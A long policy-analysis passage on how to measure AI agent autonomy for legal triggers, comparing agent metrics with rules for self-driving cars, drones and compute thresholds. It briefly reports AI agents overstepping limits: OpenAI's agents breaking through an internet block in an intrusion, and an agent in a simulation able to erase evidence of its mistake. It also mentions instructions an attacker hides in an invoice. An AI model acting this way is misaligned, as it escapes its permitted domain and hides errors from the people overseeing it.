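The time horizon measures how hard a task is, although its name suggests running time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of tasks and then tested models on the same set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 80% reliability as well as the usual 50%. If a model does five hours of human work in 20 minutes, its horizon is five hours and its running time is 20 minutes.

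Anthropic believes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The gap in early 2026 between Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon in METR's tests and Claude Code's 42-minute turns is weak evidence for this, and Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable. METR's tests involve no human interruptions or real consequences, while Claude Code's users answer questions, change their minds and stop the agent. The results from Anthropic's staff are better evidence, though they come from one unusually expert group.

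The two measures also moved in different directions. The longest turns in Claude Code were getting shorter, while Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, reported that software forecasts made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. A fixed horizon used as a legal trigger would therefore become outdated much faster than a compute threshold. A 100-hour trigger would exclude every public model in November 2026 but, at that rate, include the best of them by the following summer.

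The horizon has other weaknesses as a legal threshold. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time was quite stable but the horizons were less so. A systematic error in the human task times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

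Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from tasks that take humans three minutes to tasks that take 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Horizons also apply mainly to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. Naam calculates that the benchmark-based estimates at 80% reliability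 are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general capability index into METR's units. Even the internal figures measure which tasks the models could complete, not how long anyone left an agent unattended.

### Reading autonomy from an agent's code

A regulator could read an agent's software instead of watching the agent run. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers looked for particular settings in the code and scored each application low, middle or high on each of five attributes. One setting, for instance, determines whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never.

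The last column below shows how well the three researchers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Attribute | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | Reaches the internet and the computer it runs on | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No limit on interactions | 0.67 |
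| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Eight of the ten applications scored high on actions and seven never consulted the user, but all of them kept at least some logs. Agreement across all five attributes was 0.64, which is respectable for a first attempt. It was lowest for actions, the attribute that most closely reflects the harm an agent could do. A reader may not notice tools that developers add outside the framework.

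The method avoids the expense and risk of running the agent, and a regulator could apply it before release. But code can show only that an approval setting exists, not what each user chooses, so an application with thousands of different deployments will get one score. In a few of the applications, one sub-agent consulted a person while the other sub-agents worked without consulting anyone. A regulator who looked only for "a human in the loop" would have found one and missed most of the activity. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on what the person is approving, which their scale does not record.

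Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, which may be the paper's most useful finding for lawmakers. A rule about a framework's default settings would bind one organisation and could affect every application built on that framework.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually cannot read the code of commercial agents, so they depend on what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It is based on public documents and correspondence with the companies, not on tests of the agents.

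The five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues were usually enough to estimate roughly how autonomous an agent was, but most products covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent can answer a question at the lowest level and act on websites at the second-highest, in the same chat window. On business platforms, the level similarly changed between design and use. An employee makes most of the decisions while designing an agent, but once the agent is in use, an incoming email or a change in a database can trigger it with nobody involved. If a company reported only one autonomy level for such a platform, a regulator would learn very little about how autonomously its agents run.

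Information about controls was less complete. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not individual ones. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Ten showed detailed records of their actions.

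The gaps were even larger on safety. Companies had published nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, and only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. When Staufer and colleagues invited the companies to correct the entries, only four made substantive comments.

A company may have information that it leaves out of its public documents. A platform that bills by usage, for example, must count some form of usage, and a law could require it to report those counts. The Index identifies a harder problem in products such as HubSpot's Breeze, where the platform and the customer jointly produce the deployed agent. Neither has all the information needed to measure the agent's autonomy, because the platform cannot anticipate every way that customers will use the agent and the customer cannot inspect how the model works.

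### One night's work in three units

Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm leaves a coding agent running from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. to speed up its web shop. The agent works on a sealed copy of the shop's code with no internet access. In the morning, a programmer reads the proposed changes and decides whether to use them. The firm then deletes the copy and the agent's notes.

This agent scores very high on running time because it runs unattended for eight hours, about ten times as long as the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code. It scores just as high on auto-approval, since nobody approves any step. It scores low on tool access because it can't change anything outside the copy, and it keeps no memory. The firm's invoice agent has nearly the opposite profile. It may finish a batch of payments in four minutes, but it keeps records for months, and the firm may not be able to recover the money.

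The coding agent's score also depends on the unit. During the night it completes 20 rounds of work. In each round the model replies three times: it asks to read six files, then to edit two, then to run the shop's tests. If each reply is a *step*, the totals are:

Steps: 20 × 3 = 60

Tool calls: 20 × (6 + 2 + 1) = 180

Seconds: 8 × 3,600 = 28,800

| Unit | Total for the night | Invented legal limit | Over the limit? |
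|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 28,800 | 3,600 | Yes |
| Steps | 60 | 100 | No |
| Tool calls | 180 | 100 | Yes |

A small change in the software can reverse these answers. If the model asked for one file at a time, each request would be a separate step, and the agent would take 180 steps to do the same work. Running time is just as easy to change. Suppose the tests take up 440 of the 480 minutes and the model the other 40. If the firm spreads the tests across ten machines and pays for a model that is 2.5 times as fast, the job takes

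440 ÷ 10 + 40 ÷ 2.5 = 44 + 16 = 60 minutes

The agent no longer exceeds a one-hour limit, although it makes the same changes with the same freedom and nobody is any more awake.

A law could reduce the problem by counting only actions with effects outside the sealed copy, much as Osogami suggests. The coding agent would then score zero and the invoice agent would not. Someone would still have to decide which effects count and check that the copy is actually sealed.

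### How training compute compares

Training compute looks much tidier, since each model has one total. That total also depends on what the law includes. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data:

With fine-tuning: 8 × 10²⁵ + 1.5 × 10²⁵ = 9.5 × 10²⁵

With artificial data as well: 9.5 × 10²⁵ + 1 × 10²⁵ = 1.05 × 10²⁶

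The same model can be below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations if the law counts only training and fine-tuning, and above it if the law also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, as the EU does for its own lower threshold. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computation used for a larger model that taught a smaller one.

The rules on what to include change this total by about 30%, while faster equipment cut the coding agent's running time to an eighth. Training compute is also fixed once training ends, but an agent's autonomy can change whenever somebody changes a setting. There are also far more deployments than models.

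A scaffold can record every tool call exactly, with a timestamp, while many published compute figures are estimates based on a model's size and training data. Under laws that use compute thresholds, developers calculate their own totals, so those figures are not independently checked either. Even with a precise compute total, a regulator would still have to guess what the model can do and with what access.

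Operation-based triggers look most workable when they depend on a simple fact about one deployment, such as whether the agent can pay anyone without approval. Nobody has to agree on a unit of measurement, and the firm can check the fact in its own settings. An outsider might struggle to verify it, however, as the poor agreement on actions among Cihon and colleagues' raters suggests.

### The privacy cost of measurement

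The measures that intrude least on privacy are also the least informative. A regulator needs only times and totals to find out how long an agent ran or how many tools it called. But judging whether an action was reversible requires knowing what the agent did, and that may mean reading a customer's complaint or a patient's record.

Anthropic had Claude read each tool call, with the surrounding instructions and conversation, and assign it to a category. Privacy constraints prevented the company's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they tested the classifications against internal data where they could. The system also dropped any group of actions that came from too few customers. This protects customers whose unusual use could identify them, but it also hides the rare uses that a regulator looking for a dangerous deployment would want to find.

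Better measurement would intrude further on customers' privacy. If Anthropic could reliably link the requests from a customer's agent, it could measure how long the agent runs, but it could also follow the customer's business from hour to hour. Anthropic calls for research across the industry on ways to link requests without giving up privacy.

Measuring autonomy could also harm employees, because a record of how often a worker approves, interrupts or overrules an agent shows how that worker spends the day. Jellyfish Research combined activity data from Claude Code with productivity measures from GitHub, a site where programmers store their code. An employer with both kinds of data could use a safety log to rank its staff, and staff who knew this might click "approve" faster.

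One compromise is for the deployer to keep the detailed log and report only totals, with the regulator entitled to see the full log after an incident. The regulator would then have to trust the totals, as it mostly trusts developers' compute figures now. The deployer would also have a new store of sensitive data to protect from theft. At 300 emails a day, a full log of the invoice agent's work would hold about 110,000 messages after a year, including bank details and home addresses.

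## What the regulation of automated vehicles shows

Regulators of road vehicles have long used autonomy as a legal trigger. California, for example, passed a law on self-driving cars in 2012. Regulators have mostly avoided having to measure autonomy. Instead, the manufacturer states how its system and a person are meant to share the driving, and the legal duties follow from that division.

### Who watches the road and who takes over

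The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and several scales for AI agents borrow from it. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) separates controlling steering and speed from watching the road and responding to it. It also covers who takes over if the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
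|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready to respond |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

The most important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to keep watching the road even while the car steers itself. A Level 3 user may look away but must respond when the system signals them to take over. At Level 4 the user can sleep, because the system can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

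Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions in which the system works. Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which it is built to operate, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A Level 5 system can drive on any road and in any conditions that an ordinary human driver could manage.

The level does not measure how well a car drives. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs much better technology. SAE International therefore treats the level and the domain separately and requires both for a full description, much as Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from the tools it has. The level also applies to the feature in use, so one car might have Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 valet parking.

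According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer intended. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and the user is still the person who should take over. A prototype built for Level 4 also remains Level 4 when the company puts a safety driver in it.

Applied to AI agents, this approach would treat an owner as the agent's supervisor even if the owner approves two hundred payments a day without reading them. Regulators would not have to measure the owner's attention, but they would not learn whether any supervision took place. The approach also gives the manufacturer considerable influence over which duties it has.

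### From a safety driver to an empty car

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to have a permit to test on public roads a car built for Level 3, 4 or 5 automation. Suppose a company wants to run a taxi service with ten driverless cars in Sacramento.

1. The company tests the cars away from public roads, in conditions as close as practicable to those they will meet, and decides that they are safe enough to continue.
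2. It applies to test with a safety driver. It must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, identify each car and its software version, and submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The drivers need training and good driving records. The company may carry members of the public but may not charge them.
3. After 50,000 miles of automated driving throughout the intended domain, the company may apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat. It submits records of system failures, crashes and hard braking, and explains how a car will stop safely. It must also have remote staff whom the emergency services can reach within 30 seconds.
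4. After another 50,000 miles without a driver, it may apply to deploy the cars. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a further safety case and records of any car that got stuck in traffic. The company must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside their domain and that they save sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.
5. The DMV gives public notice and decides whether the testing has shown that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate rules for robotaxis.

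Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV a lot of discretion. Heavy lorries follow the same path but need a million miles in total, at least 200,000 of them in California.

The mileage cannot show that the taxis are as safe as human drivers. Suppose they covered all 100,000 miles without a crash. By the same statistical rule that applied to test runs of Osogami's agents, the DMV could be 95% confident only that the crash rate was below

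3 ÷ 100,000 miles, or about one crash every 33,000 miles

American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven. The company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that the taxis were no worse. The decision therefore has to rest largely on the safety case. The miles are more useful for revealing common problems, such as a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag.

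The permit is tied to how the cars operate. During driverless testing, the company needs fresh approval for any of seven changes:

- a different SAE level
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- different days or hours
- fewer restrictions on difficult conditions
- a different make or model of car

An application to make one of these changes requires at least 25,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and an updated safety case. New driving software is not on the list, although it could affect safety far more than an extra hour of service each evening. If a law for AI agents copied the list, a firm would need approval to give its agent more freedom but not to replace the agent's model.

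California's DMV can also reverse part of an approval. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the department's enforcement options, and the testing rules let the department require a safety driver again. A regulator of AI agents could similarly restore a human approval step or remove an agent's access to one tool without shutting down the whole system.

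The rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that a truck drivers' union has promised legal action and that leading state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### Britain, the United Nations and the US government

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tests both how a car operates and what it is capable of. To authorise a car as self-driving, the government must find that it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. A company must be responsible for how each authorised car drives.

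The person in the driving seat, or "user-in-charge", then has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. As Interface explains, the manufacturer or software developer is liable for those offences instead. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and gives them enough time to do so. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates the injured person promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to work out whether the software or the brakes failed. The government plans to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to interpret the immunity.

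The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life and must show that any simulations they rely on are credible.

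The January draft held automated driving systems to the standard of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to a record of the forum's March session posted on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits a task with endless variations but leaves more to the judgement of the officials who read the safety case.

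The regulation has been adopted but is not yet in force, because governments that are party to the underlying treaty have six months to object. It will probably take effect in early 2027 at the soonest. The US is not party to that treaty but belongs to a second agreement, for which the UN forum drafted a parallel text. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that countries would have to put this version into effect through their own rulemaking.

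US federal regulation relies more on reports after a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes under a standing order last revised in June 2025. Federal vehicle standards and duties to report defects also apply. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has invited manufacturers to publish voluntary safety assessments, but Covington says companies have tended to submit only general descriptions. NHTSA does not approve or comment on these documents.

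California has made itself less dependent on the federal order. Companies that test there must send the DMV the full crash report they prepare for NHTSA. If NHTSA withdraws its order, the June 2025 requirements will continue to apply in California.

### Uber's monitoring drivers

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. Each car had an employee at the wheel. Uber argued that the cars could not yet drive without someone monitoring them, so they were no more "autonomous" in law than an ordinary car with driver assistance.

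The wording gave some support to this argument by Uber. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2016), a draft from that September, defined an autonomous vehicle by its ability to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". It also excluded driver-assistance systems that lacked this ability. Uber's reading would have exempted most early testing, since companies use safety drivers when they do not yet trust the software.

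The DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars about a week after the launch. Uber moved them to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following March. Uber lost the dispute in practice, but no court ruled on its interpretation.

The California DMV has since closed the gap. An earlier version of its testing rules applied to a car in autonomous mode "with or without" a person actively supervising it. The 2026 rules state that a monitor's presence does not affect whether a car is an autonomous test vehicle. They also cover cars "designed with the goal" of working at Level 3 or above, so a company can no longer avoid the rules by arguing that its prototype can't yet work at that level.

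A later crash showed why having a human monitor should not remove the duty. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. A law on AI agents that exempted every system with a human monitor would also exempt systems whose monitors were not paying attention. The kitchen-equipment firm could avoid the law by asking an employee to keep the agent's window open on a second screen.

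### Tesla and the Level 2 label

Tesla has long classed its driver-assistance systems, including the one it sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as Level 2. A Level 2 car needs no California testing permit, safety case or minimum mileage. NHTSA's order covers Level 2 systems but requires their manufacturers to report a narrower set of crashes.

The maker of a car that handles most of a journey can therefore have lighter duties than the maker of a less able prototype built for Level 4. This follows from the purpose of the levels, because Tesla tells its drivers to watch the road and the Level 4 company does not. The difference makes sense if Tesla's drivers do watch, but they have less reason to pay attention when the system seldom makes mistakes.

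In December 2025, California's DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers, and threatened to suspend Tesla's sales. Tesla avoided the suspension, according to a headline in Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The case concerned Tesla's marketing, so it did not move the systems to a higher level.

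The Level 2 label also did not settle who was responsible for a crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla and a driver each partly responsible for a death in 2019, when the driver, who was using Autopilot, looked away to find a dropped phone. Tesla had not needed a permit because of the label, but it could still be sued for damages.

The 2026 rules give California more ways to question such a label. To decide whether a car has a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature, the DMV may rely on any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the news media. It still has to show what the feature can do or was designed by the manufacturer to do, because frequent misuse by drivers does not change the level. For AI agents, this suggests comparing a developer's advertising with its compliance documents. A company might advertise an agent as a night-shift employee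 that needs no supervision, but tell the regulator that a person supervises every step.

### What carries over to AI agents

A regulator could ask who is supposed to check an agent's work and who takes over when it fails, and would then not have to choose between counting seconds, steps and tool calls. But car manufacturers build this division of work into the vehicle, and an owner cannot change Level 2 assistance to Level 4 automation in the settings. The kitchen-equipment firm can remove its approval step in a minute, so both the firm and the developer would have to declare the division of work, unless the developer locked the setting.

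California's rules also partly address how to decide whether a person is in a position to intervene. They set response times, such as the 30 seconds for reaching remote staff. Within two minutes of receiving an emergency official's message, a company must tell its fleet to leave an area. It must also explain how it decides how many remote assistants to have available. A law on agents could require that a named person be able to stop a payment within two minutes, and an inspector could test this at any hour.

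The operational design domain is harder to transfer. The invoice agent's domain might be invoices in English, from 40 approved suppliers, for up to £2,000, on working days. The scaffold could enforce the supplier list, the amounts and the dates. It could not limit what an email might contain, including instructions an attacker had hidden in an invoice. Roads vary too, but lanes, signs and traffic laws restrict what a car is likely to meet, whereas a general-purpose agent may receive a task that nobody has given it before.

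An agent may also find a way to leave its domain without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion. California requires manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved conditions, and driving software does not look for ways around that restriction. A developer's promise about an agent's limits would need regular security testing to be as reliable as the car maker's certificate.

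A car can usually stop safely, but the invoice agent with the 50-action limit could not. Vehicles have a milder version of this problem, since a taxi that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. California requires companies testing without drivers to report such cases monthly. Developers could borrow the idea of a minimal risk condition by specifying, for each type of task, what an agent must finish or undo before it shuts down.

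Crash reporting works partly because crashes are hard to miss, since they often leave damaged cars and witnesses. A wrong payment by an AI agent may go unnoticed until the annual accounts, and the agent in DeBardeleben's failed simulation could remove the evidence of its mistake. Many incidents would therefore go unreported even if reporting were required, and regulators could not treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety.

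Registration also depends on cars being physical objects. The Sacramento company has ten cars, each with a number plate and an identification number, and the DMV knows which company is testing them. A firm can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon and delete them by the evening. Registering the firm or the product would be more practical than registering every copy, but would not help much with an open-weight model that someone runs on a home computer.

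California's definition of a manufacturer is easier to adapt. It includes anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing autonomous technology, as well as the company that built the vehicle. An equivalent rule for agents would give duties to the software company that adds tools and removes approval steps, even if it did not train the model.

### Ability as a condition of freedom

Vehicle rules combine operation-based and capability-based triggers. Whether a company needs a permit depends on how it intends the car and a person to share the driving, which is close to an operation-based trigger. To remove that person, the company needs evidence that the car drives well enough in a stated domain. Evidence that the car will operate without a driver, or that it drives well somewhere else, is not enough.

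Laws on frontier AI impose more duties as models become more capable, whereas a more capable car gets more freedom because it is less likely to crash. The rules differ because better driving software gives a car hardly any new ways to cause harm, while a better general-purpose model may make fewer mistakes with invoices but also be better at hacking into a bank.

A law for agents modelled on vehicle permits would therefore need two tests, one for competence at the intended job and one for dangerous abilities outside it. The first test is feasible for a narrow job. To be 95% confident that the invoice agent makes a mistake less than once in 1,000 payments, the firm would need to supervise about 3,000 payments without finding an error. The result would hold only while the model and the kind of invoice stayed much the same, and the firm would learn little from it about the same agent's ability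 to manage the warehouse.

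## What the regulation of drones and automated trading shows

EU drone law is one of the fullest examples of operation-based triggers, because the duties depend mostly on where the operator flies the drone and who is underneath. The same drone can fly freely over a field but need official permission to cross the next street. Automated trading is more like AI agents in that it involves only software, and European law attaches duties to trading that runs with little human intervention.

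### Europe's three categories of flight

Regulation (EU) 2019/947 divides drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. An open flight needs no permission in advance, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground, remain in the pilot's sight and keep away from crowds. Within that weight limit, heavier drones must stay farther from people. A drone under 250 grams may pass over someone in the street, while the heaviest must keep 150 metres from homes, shops and parks.

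A flight that breaks any of these limits usually moves into the *specific* category. If a farmer uses a drone to inspect a hedge in full view and then flies it behind a wood, the flight leaves the open category even though the drone's hardware and software haven't changed.

Operators of drones in the "specific" category don't need to do a full risk assessment if their flight fits a predefined scenario. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) include a scenario for flights beyond the pilot's sight over controlled ground in a sparsely populated area. The drone may fly up to 2 km from the pilot if an observer watches the airspace, and up to 1 km otherwise.

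The *certified* category is closest to ordinary aviation. It covers drones that carry people, drones that carry dangerous goods posing a high risk to others, and flights too risky for the specific category.

### One delivery flight through the risk assessment

For other flights in the specific category, operators can use a method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment). EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the current version. SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are uninvolved in the flight.

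Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm wants to deliver spare parts with a drone that is 1.5 metres across and can reach 30 metres per second. The route crosses a suburb with up to 3,000 people per square kilometre, and most of it is out of the pilot's sight. The firm starts with ground risk, which runs from 1 to 10. This is part of the published table:

| People per km² | Drone up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
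|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The drone is too big and too fast for the first column, so its ground risk is 6. The firm can then claim reductions. Most people on the route are indoors and the drone could not break through a roof, which takes off one point. A parachute with medium-quality evidence behind it takes off another:

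6 − 1 − 1 = 4

Air risk, the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, runs from *a* (hardly any) to *d* (busy airspace). Assume that the national authority has put this suburb in class *c*. The two results together give an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how much the firm must prove:

| Air risk | Final ground risk 2 or less | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
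| Class b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| Class c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| Class d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The flight is at level IV with or without the parachute, since ground risks of 4 and 5 both give level IV in air-risk class *c*. To reach a lower level, the firm also has to reduce the air risk. It could post observers along the route, so that the drone is always within sight of somebody who can scan the sky and warn the pilot. That would lower the air risk from *c* to *b* and bring the flight down to level III.

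The drop from level IV to level III reduces the evidence a firm must provide. SORA has 17 safety objectives, such as trained crew and recovery from human error. At level IV the firm must meet four of them to a high standard and 13 to a medium one. At level III it must meet one to a high standard, nine to a medium one and six to a low one, and it doesn't have to provide evidence for those six. The authority may also accept the drone designer's own statement that the design complies at level III, while EASA has to verify the design at level IV.

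Under SORA, a risk assessment method for drone operations, human observers can take the place of an outside review of the machine. A law on AI agents could allow the same substitution, for example by requiring an independent test only if nobody checks payments before they go out. However, SORA is more realistic than most proposals for agents about what a person can do. It assumes that an observer cannot spot aircraft more than about 3.7 km away, and that a warning should reach the pilot in less than 15 seconds. No comparable figures exist for how many invoices an agent's owner can check before they stop reading them.

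### What the assessment counts

Autonomy is not an input to the assurance level. The EU bars drones from the open category if the pilot cannot intervene, but in the specific category a highly automated drone gets the same ground and air scores as one that a pilot steers by hand. Supervision affects the result mainly through credits such as the one for observers.

The drone rules do take capability into account, through speed. The firm must assess risk using the drone's highest possible speed, even if it promises to fly at half that, because, as EASA points out, that limit might not hold once the operator loses control. OpenAI's agents showed a similar failure of limits when they broke through a block on their internet access. A regulator of AI agents who followed EASA would accept an operator's limits for normal operation, but would assess the worst case by what the model could do if those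 limits failed.

Operators can also game an assessment based on maps. Under SORA, the average population around the flight area determines how securely the drone must be kept inside it, so an operator could change the average by adding empty countryside to the plan. EASA tells operators not to include areas they don't intend to use.

SORA covers only deaths among people on the ground and in other aircraft, and leaves privacy, security and damage to critical infrastructure to other rules. EASA notes that deaths are well defined and that hardly any go unreported. Harm from AI agents is much harder to add up, because their mistakes range from a lost invoice to a break-in at another company and have no common unit.

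### American rules within and beyond sight

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has regulated small commercial drones since 2016 under rules called Part 107. According to AIN (2026), an aviation news service, the rules originally allowed drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) to fly in daylight and within sight, with some exceptions by waiver. The FAA has since relaxed the daylight rule, but the line-of-sight rule remains. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that in practice a pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in view for the whole flight.

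Line of sight is a good legal test because anyone can work out that a drone behind a hill is out of view, whereas a regulator can't measure whether the pilot is paying attention. It is an imperfect proxy for attention, since a pilot with a clear view of the drone may be looking at a phone.

Drones that need registration must also broadcast *Remote ID*, a signal that gives the drone's identity and position, and the location of its controller or take-off point. A police officer on the ground can read it, roughly as they would a number plate.

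The proposed Part 108 rules would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and received more than a million public comments, but the rules are not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final text since 10 July, with a statutory deadline of 7 December. The FAA had already missed a 1 February deadline set by executive order.

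DroneXL (2026), a trade site, blames that delay on a dispute over who gives way. Under the proposal, drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones in some places, but not near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened the consultation to take further comments on this point with the notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

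The main duties appear in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (the letters stand for "beyond visual line of sight"):

- **Area:** the operator needs approval for where it flies and gives an approximate number of flights a day. Drones stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres).
- **Scale:** lower-risk operators need a permit. A bigger fleet, or heavier or faster drones, requires a certificate, which comes with a closer review, a training programme and a system for managing safety.
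- **People below:** restrictions increase over five categories of population density, and drones may not fly over large open-air gatherings.
- **Machine:** drones may weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their load. Manufacturers test them against industry standards instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate.
- **Records and reports:** the operator logs every flight, and reports losses of control, security breaches and any damage above $500.

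The FAA expects most of these flights to be autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising, according to DroneXL (2025). Under the proposal, a certified company would fill two roles, neither of which requires a pilot's licence: an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who watch the flights and step in if necessary.

Part 107 puts responsibility on the individual pilot, even one who works for a company, as the trade site DRONELIFE points out. Part 108 would put it on the company. Licensing the company makes sense when nobody is steering, and the same approach would suit AI agents, whose owners rarely direct each step. But Part 108 would also rely on a flight coordinator to notice trouble among drones that seldom need help, and Uber's reliance on a safety driver had the same weakness. The proposal sets no general limit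 on how many drones one person can watch, because the FAA would judge plans to fly several at once case by case.

### The 249-gram drone

American hobbyists must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams. An FAA task force arrived at that figure in 2015 by estimating how hard a falling drone would have to hit someone to kill them. A 250-gram drone falling at 25 metres per second has an energy of

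½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules

The EU's own registration rule uses 250 grams or an impact of more than 80 joules, so the two limits nearly coincide.

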